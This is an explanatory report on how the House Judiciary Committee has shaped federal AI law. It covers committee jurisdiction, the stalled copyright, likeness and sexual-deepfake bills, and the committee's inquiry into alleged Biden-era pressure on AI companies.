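# The House Judiciary Committee's Record and Influence on Federal AI Law

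## What the committee controls in AI law

The House Committee on the Judiciary is a standing committee of the United States House of Representatives, created in 1813. It drafts and examines bills on the federal courts, crime, copyright, patents, antitrust and civil liberties, and investigates how the government applies the laws on those subjects. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects nearly all of them. The committee will probably consider any bill on whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books, who pays when an AI product injures someone, or whether faking a person's voice is a crime.

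Since 2023, members of the House Judiciary Committee have held hearings on AI law, sponsored bills on the subject and opened an inquiry into alleged AI censorship. The committee needs very little outside consent to investigate, but many people outside it must agree before a bill becomes law. This difference matters when judging whether the committee has shaped AI policy more through inquiry and argument than through statute.

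### The path of a bill

A Congress lasts two years. The 118th covered 2023 and 2024, and the 119th covers 2025 and 2026. A bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of its Congress, and its sponsor has to start again in the next one.

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes how a bill usually moves through a House committee. After a member introduces a bill, the Speaker of the House refers it to one or more committees according to its subject. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses give their views, but a bill can advance without one. Members then amend the bill and vote on it at a meeting called a markup. If a majority agrees, the committee reports the bill, or sends it to the full House.

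Leaders of the majority party then decide which reported bills get time on the House floor. Most of these bills go through a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. For the others, the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of 13 seats, sets the terms of debate, and a simple majority can pass the bill. The Senate must then pass the same text, and ending debate there usually takes 60 of 100 votes. The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

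Committees receive far more bills than they can work through, and most go no further. The chair picks which bills get a hearing or a markup, and can leave a bill alone without a vote or an explanation. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect a majority to support the bill, so a bill without enough support usually gets no committee vote. House leaders can bring a bill to the floor without a committee report, but they do so less often.

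### Which AI bills go to Judiciary

The House divides subjects among its committees in Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives*. Judiciary's list has 19 entries, and AI is not one of them. The committee's claim to AI bills comes from older subjects on the list: copyrights, patents and trademarks; "judicial proceedings, civil and criminal"; civil liberties; protection of trade against "unlawful restraints and monopolies" (antitrust); and criminal law. In 2015 the House added "criminalization" to the criminal law entry, which strengthens the committee's claim to bills that create new federal crimes.

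Judiciary's authority over civil liability is less clear because its entries in Rule X do not mention torts (wrongs for which one person can sue another) or product liability. The committee's own rules assign both to one of its subcommittees, but a bill that creates a right to sue does not automatically go to Judiciary. For example, a 1962 House precedent places bills creating civil remedies for false advertising with the Committee on Energy and Commerce.

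Energy and Commerce is Judiciary's main rival for AI bills. Its jurisdiction includes consumer protection, interstate commerce generally, and interstate communications, and a sponsor could fit most rules for AI products under at least one of those. An old precedent also gives it bills on the carriage of "indecent and harmful pictures", a subject close to that of the Take It Down Act, the 2025 statute against sexual deepfakes. The committee handles narrower technical matters too. The House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Markup of 6 Bills, Subcommittee on Communications and Technology* (2026) lists an AI for Secure Networks Act among the bills scheduled for September 1, 2026.

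The Committee on Science, Space, and Technology has a narrower jurisdiction. It covers scientific research, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of that research, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and guidelines.

The Senate Judiciary Committee covers a similar range of subjects to its House counterpart, including copyright, antitrust and civil liberties. But the Senate nearly always refers a bill to a single committee, the one responsible for the bill's main subject. A bill that two House committees share may therefore go to only one Senate committee, which may not be Judiciary.

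Sponsors have a good deal of influence over which committees receive a House bill because they choose its wording. Language within a committee's jurisdiction triggers a referral to that committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*. The House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes the day-to-day referral decisions for the Speaker. When a bill falls within several committees' jurisdictions, each receives the whole bill but is supposed to act only on the parts within its own.

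The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act, H.R. 8893, shows how little the title matters. The name suggests consumer protection, which belongs to Energy and Commerce. But the House Science Committee Republicans describe a bill that directs NIST to support research and standards for detecting AI-generated content and disclosing its origin. Science handled it. A sponsor worried about the same fake recording could have written several quite different bills:

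| What the bill would do | Matching subject in Rule X | Likely House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Direct NIST to develop detection standards | NIST | Science |
| Require companies to label synthetic audio for consumers | Consumer protection | Energy and Commerce |
| Make a malicious imitation a federal crime | Criminalization | Judiciary |
| Create an intellectual property right in a person's voice | Copyrights and trademarks, by analogy | Judiciary |
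| Combine labels with a new crime | Both subjects | Energy and Commerce and Judiciary |

The fourth row covers roughly the same subject as the NO FAKES Act, a bill on digital replicas (computer-generated imitations of a real person's voice or appearance).

In the last row, Judiciary's control depends heavily on which committee the Speaker names as primary, meaning the one responsible for the bill's main subject. Speakers rarely set a deadline for the primary committee, but once it reports the bill, they usually set one for the other committees, which must finish by then or lose the bill. Jordan can therefore hold a bill indefinitely if Judiciary is primary, but he can mostly only delay it if Energy and Commerce is primary and wants to advance it.

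Bills also tend to go to the committee that received earlier bills of the same type, and the committee where a law originated has the presumptive claim to amendments to it. A sponsor who wants to avoid Judiciary therefore has a reason to amend a communications statute instead of the copyright code.

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, raises the same problem on a larger scale. Congress can preempt state law because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over conflicting state law. It can replace state rules with a federal standard, or it can impose a moratorium, which bars states from enforcing or passing certain laws for a set number of years. House Republicans tried to enact a moratorium for AI in 2025. In June, Kelley (2026) described a newer version, a bipartisan House proposal, in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

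Neither Judiciary's list of subjects nor Energy and Commerce's includes preemption, so jurisdiction over a preemption bill seems to depend on the subject of the state laws it would displace. Judiciary has a good claim to a bill overriding state product-liability law, while a bill overriding state consumer rules for chatbots seems to belong to Energy and Commerce. A broad bill overriding both kinds of law would give both committees a claim.

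### The chair, the subcommittees and the subpoena

Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, has chaired the committee since January 2023. Jamie Raskin of Maryland is the ranking member, the committee's senior Democrat. Jerrold Nadler of New York held that post in the 118th Congress. The House Judiciary Committee's *Rules of Procedure* (2025) lists 25 Republicans and 19 Democrats as members, so Jordan can lose a few Republican votes and still win a vote that every Democrat opposes.

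Darrell Issa, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee with the most obvious connection to AI, which in the 118th Congress was the Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, and the Internet. A 2024 Federalist Society article describes three hearings there on AI and intellectual property, including one in Los Angeles on imitations of people's voices and likenesses. At that hearing, Issa said the committee would use the testimony both to draft legislation and to seek more enforcement from agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which already have authority over deceptive practices.

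In the 119th Congress the committee added "Artificial Intelligence" to the subcommittee's name. The subcommittee's formal remit covers copyright, patents, the courts and "emerging technologies", but gives it no separate authority over AI. Two other subcommittees received remits that explicitly mention AI. One handles the effect of AI regulation on constitutional rights, civil liberties and tort liability, and the other handles its effect on antitrust and administrative law. A fourth subcommittee handles federal criminal law. No subcommittee chair is responsible for AI as a whole, so only Jordan can set the committee's priorities across all of it.

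Jordan also controls the committee's main investigative tool, the subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony. House rules let every standing committee issue subpoenas and delegate that power to its chair, as Judiciary has done. Jordan must consult Raskin and provide a draft at least one calendar day ahead, but he does not need Raskin's agreement. He can waive the day's notice in an emergency. He can also order depositions, which are formal interviews outside a hearing.

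A committee subpoena must concern a subject within the committee's jurisdiction, and its recipient may refuse to comply. Enforcement can then require action by the whole House, and often by a court. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)* (2025) gives an example from outside AI. In the 118th Congress, the House authorized lawsuits to enforce Judiciary subpoenas, including one for recordings of a special counsel's interviews with President Joe Biden, and in January 2025 it let the chair continue the lawsuits.

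Jordan can decide to issue a subpoena himself, normally with a day's notice to Raskin, while a new copyright rule for AI needs majorities in committee and in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the President's signature. Jordan has sent companies letters and subpoenas in the AI censorship inquiry. These can make internal documents public and worry a company's lawyers, but they cannot create a right to sue or change what the law requires of anyone. A chair who expects his bills to fail on the floor still has an obvious reason to spend time on letters and subpoenas.

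### Bills reported and bills enacted

A reasonable count of the committee's AI bills would include every bill mainly about AI that the Speaker referred to Judiciary, as either the primary or an additional committee. Each bill would count once per Congress, at the furthest stage it reached: referred, reported, passed by the House or enacted. Text that became law as part of another bill would need a separate line, because the original bill would otherwise appear to have failed.

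Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports "dozens" of bills across both chambers to regulate or promote the AI industry. That press figure covers every committee, so it cannot serve as a total for Judiciary in either the 118th or the 119th Congress.

In recent Congresses, only a few of every hundred bills have become law, so a committee could have nearly all its AI bills fail without doing worse than average. Whether it reports bills to the full House is a fairer test than whether they become law, because the chair largely controls reporting.

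The House Science Committee is an example of what a willing committee can do. It reported ten AI bills in one markup on June 25, 2026 (date inferred from Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Eight passed without a dissenting vote, and the other two had one vote against each. One bill would write the federal AI standards office into law. Others would fund AI education, expand researchers' access to computing power and create a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems.

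The comparison somewhat favors the Science Committee. According to summaries by the committee's Republicans, none of its ten bills creates a crime or a right to sue, and several ask only for voluntary guidelines. Laws on Judiciary's subjects tend to leave some group worse off. If artists gain a right to payment, for example, AI companies have to pay. Zoe Lofgren and Deborah Ross, Democrats who sit on both committees, each offered the replacement text for one of the ten Science bills, so a shortage of interested members on Judiciary does not explain the difference.

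In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, published in the trade publication Broadband Breakfast on September 17, Saxena (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. If that total includes the ten from the Science Committee, only one bill came from elsewhere. It is probably a bill Saxena mentions that would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI, since it matches none of the ten. Those duties look more like Energy and Commerce's subject than Judiciary's, so my best estimate is that Judiciary cleared none of the bills that summer, and one at most.

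These totals also depend partly on what counts as an "AI bill." The day before Saxena's article, the House passed a bill on how data centers affect energy costs, according to an Associated Press story in the same publication. That bill was evidently not among the 11, although Science had included a bill on measuring data centers' energy and water use among its ten.

House leaders, not the committees, account for the stall on the floor. *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported on September 18 that the House had gone home early and would not return until after the November elections. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reported that Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation on September 29, as AI executives visited the White House. A Judiciary bill would have faced the same obstacle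 even if the committee had supported it unanimously. A bill that never received a markup is therefore better evidence about Jordan's committee than a reported bill that never received a floor vote.

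## Bills on copyright, likeness and sexual deepfakes

By that test, the committee has a weak record on the use of copyrighted work to train AI models, imitations of people's voices and faces, and sexual deepfakes. It appears to have held no markup on any of the main bills. The only one that became law went through the Energy and Commerce Committee.

| Bill | Main effect | Furthest point by early December 2026 |
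|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act (118th Congress) | Developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on | Lapsed in House Judiciary |
| No AI FRAUD Act (118th) | Property right in a person's voice and likeness | Lapsed in House Judiciary |
| TRAIN Act (119th) | Copyright owners can subpoena training records | In House Judiciary, apparently without a vote |
| NO FAKES Act (119th) | Federal right over digital replicas | Cleared Senate Judiciary; House version apparently without a vote |
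| DEFIANCE Act (119th) | Victims of sexual deepfakes can sue | Passed the Senate; no House vote |
| Take It Down Act (119th) | Publishing sexual deepfakes is a crime, and platforms must remove them | Enacted in May 2025 |

### What the copyright hearings examined

Copyright owners generally control who may copy their work, but fair use allows some copying without permission. Courts apply it case by case, considering factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The main dispute at the intellectual property subcommittee's first AI hearing, on May 17, 2023, was whether fair use covers AI training.

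In testimony published in Part I of the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), Sy Damle, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, argued that training will generally be fair use and that courts can handle the models that go too far. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, agreed. He explained that developers first train a language model on roughly a trillion words, many of them from copyrighted works, which gives it general knowledge of language and the world. They can then adapt it to a narrower job, such as tutoring, with far less data. Callison-Burch accepted that a model's output could infringe copyright and thought Congress might legislate on that.

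The other three witnesses came from creative fields and wanted developers to get permission and pay. Jeffrey Sedlik, a photographer, attacked the fair use argument most directly. Harm to a market can count heavily against fair use, and Sedlik said that stock photo agencies already sell AI companies licenses to train on pictures, so a company that copies pictures for free takes sales from an existing market.

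The creators disagreed about how payment should work. Under collective licensing, one organization licenses the works of many owners and divides the fees among them. Ashley Irwin, who led a society of composers, thought the music industry could adapt its existing system, since songs, recordings and artists all have identification numbers. Sedlik was also open to collective licensing. Dan Navarro, a songwriter, preferred negotiation in a free market and opposed compulsory licenses, which let a company use a work at a set rate without asking its owner.

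Damle rejected collective licensing altogether because training takes billions of works, far more than any American licensing scheme has covered. Issa similarly worried about how to divide a payment among a billion pieces of music. Irwin had no answer when Nadler asked how to find out which works a model had used.

The second hearing, in Los Angeles on February 2, 2024, was mainly about voices and likenesses. But Christopher Mohr, president of the Software and Information Industry Association, also addressed AI training. He argued in Part II of the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024) that courts were best placed to separate fair uses from unfair ones.

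The hearing on April 10, 2024 covered how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI before copyright protects it. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had told the subcommittee in September 2023 that copyright requires a human author, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of the U.S. Copyright Office* (2023). Her office asks applicants to disclose any AI-generated material in a work and give up their claim to that material.

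In Part III of the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), Georgetown law professor Kristelia Garcia defended the Copyright Office's approach. She argued that if she typed a one-line request for congressional testimony into ChatGPT, nobody should own the result. But if she supplied the topic, arguments and conclusions, revised the output several times and put a few of its sentences into her own draft, she should get a copyright. Sandra Aistars of George Mason University thought the office was too strict and wanted it to consider whether artists were using AI to carry out their own vision. Otherwise, she warned, AI companies could train for free on work that artists had made with AI tools.

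Garcia saw no need for legislation, and Joshua Landau, representing a technology trade association, thought existing law was adequate. Claire Laporte, from a biotechnology company, opposed extra rules on AI-assisted patents. Aistars's complaint was mostly about the Copyright Office's guidance, which the office could change without Congress. The committee's inaction on human authorship is therefore easy to defend.

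### Why the copyright bills stalled

Inaction on training data is harder to defend, because the main House bills were modest. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat on the subcommittee, introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act in 2024. According to Modern Action, a website that helps people contact Congress, the bill would have required developers of some consumer AI tools to report the copyrighted works they trained on. The Copyright Office would have posted the reports online, and failing to file one would have cost a developer at least $5,000. The bill never left committee. Schiff is now in the Senate, where he and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, are promoting a successor called the CLEAR Act, according to PYMNTS.

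Madeleine Dean, a Pennsylvania Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the narrower TRAIN Act in the House on January 22, 2026. The bill had previously existed only in the Senate (Robertson, 2026, *AI transparency bill TRAIN Act introduced in US House*). It would let a copyright owner ask a federal court for a subpoena to see a developer's training records. Dean's office compares this process to the existing one for internet piracy. Ignoring a valid subpoena could hurt the developer in a later lawsuit. In late August, Modern Action still listed the referral to Judiciary as the bill's latest action.

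These two bills would help copyright owners find out whether a developer had used their work, but they would not settle whether training is fair use. A common explanation for the delay is that Congress is waiting for the courts, and the White House's March 2026 AI framework similarly leaves fair use largely to judges. That is a reasonable argument against a statute that decides the fair use question, but it does not apply to these bills. Owners who sue can already demand a developer's records, but they need some evidence before they file.

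Disagreement among the affected industries may help explain why Jordan did not hold a vote, since it makes a bill harder to write and pass, but he could still have held one. Some companies have interests on both sides. Issa pointed out in 2023 that Microsoft, Meta and Google own large amounts of copyrighted material and also use other people's. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act despite similar disagreements and the reservations of Mohr's association.

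Republicans also disagree with each other. A Senate Republican proposal conflicted with the White House position on copyright, according to S&P Global's *Senate Republican AI proposal at odds with White House on copyright, liability* (2026). Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, warned that the proposal might exempt existing models while limiting new ones to public domain works, which would protect today's leading companies from competition. A markup on training data could have forced House Republicans to take sides. That risk probably explains the lack of a markup better than the lawsuits do, although no direct evidence shows that it influenced Jordan.

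### The NO FAKES Act

Copyright protects a recording of a song, but not necessarily the sound of the singer's voice. Someone can use AI to make a new song in that voice without copying any particular recording. Many states give people some control over commercial uses of their identity, but there is no general federal right.

The No AI FRAUD Act would have created one. Dean and Maria Salazar, a Florida Republican, introduced it on January 10, 2024, and MeriTalk reported wide support for it at the Los Angeles hearing three weeks later. The country singer Lainey Wilson endorsed it, as did Harvey Mason Jr., who runs the Recording Academy.

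Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, opposed the bill because it let people transfer the right. In Rothman's example, Taylor Swift's first record label acquires permanent rights to the young Swift's voice. The label could then release new songs in that voice and sue Swift for performing her own songs. Rothman also argued that victims of the best-known fakes could bring strong cases under existing laws. Issa agreed that no living artist should lose the ability to work. Mason replied that the bill had safeguards, including a requirement that lawyers take part in such agreements.

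The NO FAKES Act follows the same basic idea. The current Senate version, S. 4591, would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, according to *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026). An earlier version, introduced in April 2025, partly met Rothman's objection by barring people from selling the right outright during their lifetimes and limiting licenses to ten years.

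Online platforms would have to remove replicas that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reported that platforms could be liable for up to $750,000 per work and would have to monitor for replicas as well as respond to complaints.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects to these duties. Trendacosta (2026), in *Tell Congress*, called the bill another layer of internet censorship that fails to target the real privacy harms. If a comedian posted an AI parody of a senator and the senator's office complained, the platform would risk a large penalty for wrongly leaving the video up but lose very little by taking it down. It would therefore have a reason to remove even a legally protected parody. Mohr had warned in Los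 Angeles that courts would review such a law as a regulation of speech, so Congress would need to aim it at a specific harm and leave room for expressive works.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who cosponsors the bill, replies that people need protection from deceptive imitations. She argued that AI should not give scammers "a free pass" to exploit someone's voice (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn's bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The sponsors answered critics more specifically by exempting news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody from the 2025 version. Those exemptions would help a comedian in court, but they would help less when a cautious platform has to decide what to remove without a judge.

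The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved S. 4591 on June 18, 2026, despite these objections. The House Judiciary Committee had received the companion bill, H.R. 8915, on May 20.

### Issa's promised votes

Issa opened the 2023 hearing by predicting that Congress might, for once, avoid both inaction and overreaction. At a September 2025 hearing on state AI laws, he said he expected markups to follow. On June 30, 2026, he was still asking for committee votes, this time before the end of the term.

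The June hearing, announced in the House Judiciary Committee Republicans' *A Midlife Crisis* (2026), covered copyright and the internet more broadly. Legis1's *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms* (2026) described familiar disagreements. Sean Astin, president of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, wanted AI companies to get consent in advance. Mohr, appearing before the subcommittee again after more than two years, warned against restricting legitimate technology. Much of the interest had moved to a separate proposal to let courts order internet providers to block foreign piracy sites. The hearing led to no immediate legislative action.

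There is no sign that the votes Issa wanted had taken place by early December. On December 2, the House Judiciary Committee Republicans used their front page to promote reports on sports broadcasting, medical residencies and Brazilian speech rules, but no markup on AI or copyright. This is weak evidence, since a front page can omit a markup, but it does suggest where the majority was putting its effort. Between October 26 and November 2, the committee also released staff reports on immigration policy in New York City, California, Oregon and Boston.

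Issa probably deserves only part of the blame, since Jordan sets the full committee's agenda.

### What the two sexual deepfake laws would do

The Take It Down Act moved much faster. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February 2025. Energy and Commerce approved the House version 49 to 1 on April 8, and the full House passed the Senate bill 409 to 2 on April 28. President Donald Trump signed it on May 19. Judiciary never voted on it, even though it creates a federal crime. Its sponsors wrote that crime into the Communications Act, which falls within Energy and Commerce's jurisdiction.

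The DEFIANCE Act would instead give victims a right to sue. For example, a 20-year-old student could sue a former classmate who used AI to make a sexual image of her without her consent and posted it on social media.

Under the Take It Down Act, the site must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request from her and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. If it doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission can act against it. She can also report the classmate, who could face up to two years in prison. But a federal prosecutor decides whether to bring charges, and she would receive money under the act only if a court convicted the classmate and ordered restitution.

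The DEFIANCE Act would let her sue the classmate in federal court herself. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, which tracks where members of Congress stand on the bill, she could seek $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the classmate's profits. The court could add punitive damages and legal fees, order the classmate to delete the image, and let her use a pseudonym. She would have ten years to sue from the day she found the image. A victim who discovered one as a child would have ten years from turning 18.

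She could also sue a friend who had asked the classmate for the image and received it. In either case, she would have to prove that the person knew she had not consented or recklessly ignored the possibility. Labeling the image as fake would not be a defense.

The new right would not help a victim much if she could not identify the person who made the image, or if that person had no money. She might also already have a case under state law, which the bill would leave in place where it protects victims at least as well. Congress created a federal right to sue over real intimate images in 2022, but Mohr told the subcommittee in 2024 that its application to deepfakes was ambiguous at best. The main technology witness in Los Angeles thought Congress should act on this point.

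### Who is holding the DEFIANCE Act back

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act without objection on January 13, 2026. It had passed an earlier version in July 2024, which lapsed when the House did not vote on it. On November 17, 2026, the media personality Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol to ask for a House vote. She said that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote*.

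Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the New York Democrat who leads the House version, has blamed Jordan for holding up the bill. She has also blamed Speaker Johnson, according to Raw Story's *AOC floats wild theory why Mike Johnson is stonewalling 'deepfakes' bill* (2026). DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026) reports that she says it is because the bill has her name on it. Politico's sources also said there was reluctance to give her a victory. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) summarized a report that Republican leaders wanted to deny her one before a possible presidential run in 2028. Jordan does not appear to have explained the delay publicly.

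It is hard to put all the blame on Jordan because the House has two copies of the proposal, and only the companion bill, H.R. 3562, is in his committee. The Senate bill, S. 1837, is at the House desk, which means that Speaker Johnson has not sent it to a committee. He could bring it to the floor from there, either under the fast procedure or through the Rules Committee. If the House passed S. 1837 unchanged, it would go straight to the President. House leaders did the same with the Senate's Take It Down bill in 2025.

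A majority of House members could also try to force a vote with a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures. That would take time and require some Republicans to defy their leaders publicly.

Jordan may still have informal influence. House leaders usually consult the relevant committee chair before bringing up a bill, so Johnson could be holding S. 1837 because Jordan opposes it. But that would be Johnson's choice, since no rule lets Jordan veto a bill at the desk. Fight for the Future, which is campaigning for the bill, also directs its pressure at the Speaker. Its *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* describes his decision on a floor vote as the only remaining obstacle.

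The claim about Ocasio-Cortez's name is plausible but hard to prove, because it comes from unnamed sources and a sponsor with an obvious interest in it. Comparison with the Take It Down Act gives it some support. Republicans led that bill in both chambers, Melania Trump campaigned for it, and House leaders brought it to a vote within three months of Senate passage. But the 2024 version of the DEFIANCE Act also failed in the House, so worry about the 2028 election is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

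Some Republicans may oppose the DEFIANCE Act because they dislike creating new lawsuits. Issa told Garcia in April 2024 that his colleagues had a long history of trying to prevent excessive litigation, although he was discussing copyright. No Republican senator held that objection strongly enough to block the bill in January. Johnson has until the term ends to schedule a vote.

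## The inquiry into AI censorship

While those bills were pending, the committee's Republicans were investigating whether the Biden administration had tried to control AI systems' output. They made their case mainly in *Censorship's Next Frontier*, a staff report released on December 18, 2024. A committee's majority or minority staff writes such reports, which have no legal force and matter only if they reveal something new or persuade someone with more power.

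### From social media to AI

The inquiry grew out of an earlier inquiry into social media. In the 118th Congress, Jordan also chaired the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, a temporary panel within Judiciary. The subcommittee accused federal officials of pressing platforms such as Facebook to remove lawful posts.

In February 2024 the subcommittee turned to the National Science Foundation, which had funded university and nonprofit teams building software to detect misinformation. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican who sat on the subcommittee, quotes its description of these projects as "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools" and repeats its charge that the NSF spent years hiding its role. The subcommittee worried mostly about scale, since software can check far more posts than human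 moderators can.

NSF replied that it does not censor anyone and has no role in content policy. Congress had also asked for some of this research in the IOGAN Act of 2020, which directed NSF to support work on manipulated and synthetic media. The act is a good defense of a project to detect deepfakes, but a weaker defense of one to flag doubtful claims about vaccines. Stanford University, whose researchers the subcommittee had investigated over their work on election rumors, argued that such research is itself protected speech.

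The December report applied the same argument to AI models. Deleting a post from a platform leaves some trace, and its author may complain, but a chatbot trained to avoid an opinion can leave it out without the user ever knowing. The report argued that the Biden administration was pushing developers toward such omissions through regulation, research funding and direct pressure, and by working with foreign regulators. Officials said they wanted to reduce bias and misinformation. The report called those terms vague enough to cover ordinary political disagreement.

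The committee's report recommended that the government stay out of companies' decisions about misinformation or bias in algorithms and training data. It also recommended that the government stop funding "censorship-related" research and avoid AI regulation that would give officials leverage over developers.

### What the companies promised in 2023

One of the report's examples of pressure is a set of voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed a similar version that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

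The text supports part of the report's case. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agree to test new models for societal risks "such as bias and discrimination", publish what they find and prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), keeps this wording. Neither document defines bias, which could mean a hiring tool that ranks women below equally qualified men or a chatbot that gives one party's view of immigration. The committee is right that a promise this vague could affect political speech.

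But the commitments do not mention misinformation, and do not ask any company to suppress an opinion or change a particular answer. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so it did not apply to the chatbots people were using.

The report cites the White House fact sheet announcing the commitments, which goes a little further than they do. The fact sheet says the companies would release AI that "mitigates" bias and discrimination, while the commitments mostly promise testing, reporting and research. The committee's inquiry also focused on the phrase "algorithmic discrimination". In the fact sheet, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), that phrase describes an order to federal agencies, not a promise by the companies.

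The harder question is how voluntary the commitments were. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and a company could reasonably have signed in the hope of gentler rules later. But the commitments contained no penalties, and Apple waited a year to sign without any known punishment. *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press story carried by PBS, noted that they did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI* (2023) endorsed all of them and added several of the company's own. This is mild evidence against coercion, although a company under pressure might also praise the officials applying it.

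### When persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment lets officials criticize companies and try to persuade them, but not use threats to suppress speech. For example, a federal health official who thinks a chatbot is giving bad advice about vaccines can send the developer data and ask for a correction. It would probably be unconstitutional for the official to threaten an unrelated antitrust investigation unless the developer changes the chatbot's answer.

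The Supreme Court explained this line in its unanimous May 2024 decision in *NRA v. Vullo*. The National Rifle Association accused Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, of pushing insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. It said Vullo had privately offered to go easy on one insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held that this conduct, if it occurred, would violate the First Amendment.

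The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts weigh four factors, none of which decides the case alone: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided the following month, was much closer to the committee's subject. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The weaponization subcommittee had filed a brief at an earlier stage of the case. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an order against the government because they had not shown the required kind of injury. Platforms had their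 own reasons to moderate posts and had started doing so before much of the alleged pressure, so it was hard to attribute any particular removal to officials. The Court did not decide whether the officials had violated the First Amendment.

Under *Vullo*, the 2023 commitments look much more like persuasion than coercion. The White House had some power over the companies and said that regulation was coming, but the documents contain no threat against any company over its models' output. *Murthy* adds a problem of causation. AI companies have commercial reasons to avoid offensive or discriminatory products, so a developer that made its chatbot more cautious in 2023 may have done so without White House influence.

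Internal company records could change this assessment. An email in which a developer said it had altered its model because it feared a federal agency would be strong evidence for the committee. Jordan was therefore sensible to ask for such records.

### Letters and subpoenas

On March 13, 2025, Jordan asked the 16 AI companies that had signed the voluntary commitments for their communications with the Biden administration about content moderation, covering January 2020 to January 2025. He did not send a request to Elon Musk's company xAI, which had not signed.

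These requests were letters, although Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called them subpoenas. The committee's announcement, which the Benton Institute reproduced as *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, states that Jordan "sent letters". The House Judiciary Committee's *Letters* page also lists them as requests for information, but labels the previous month's demands as subpoenas. Companies have no legal duty to comply with a letter, but Jordan can follow it with a subpoena.

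| Date | Recipients | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2025 | Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok, X | Subpoenas | Foreign governments' speech rules |
| March 6, 2025 | Alphabet | Subpoena | Alleged censorship with the Biden administration |
| March 13, 2025 | 16 AI companies | Letters | Biden administration pressure over AI |
| April 17, 2025 | Reddit | Subpoena | Foreign governments' speech rules |
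| November 5, 2025 | OpenAI | Subpoena | Foreign governments' speech rules |
| March 16, 2026 | Ten technology companies | Letters about existing subpoenas | Foreign governments' speech rules |

The February subpoenas were not necessarily hostile. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship of* (2025), they would let companies hand over documents without interference from foreign governments. Rumble, a video platform, welcomed its subpoena and wanted to share what it knew about governments suppressing speech, according to Business Reporter's *US House panel subpoenas tech giants over foreign communications*. Microsoft promised to work with the committee in good faith.

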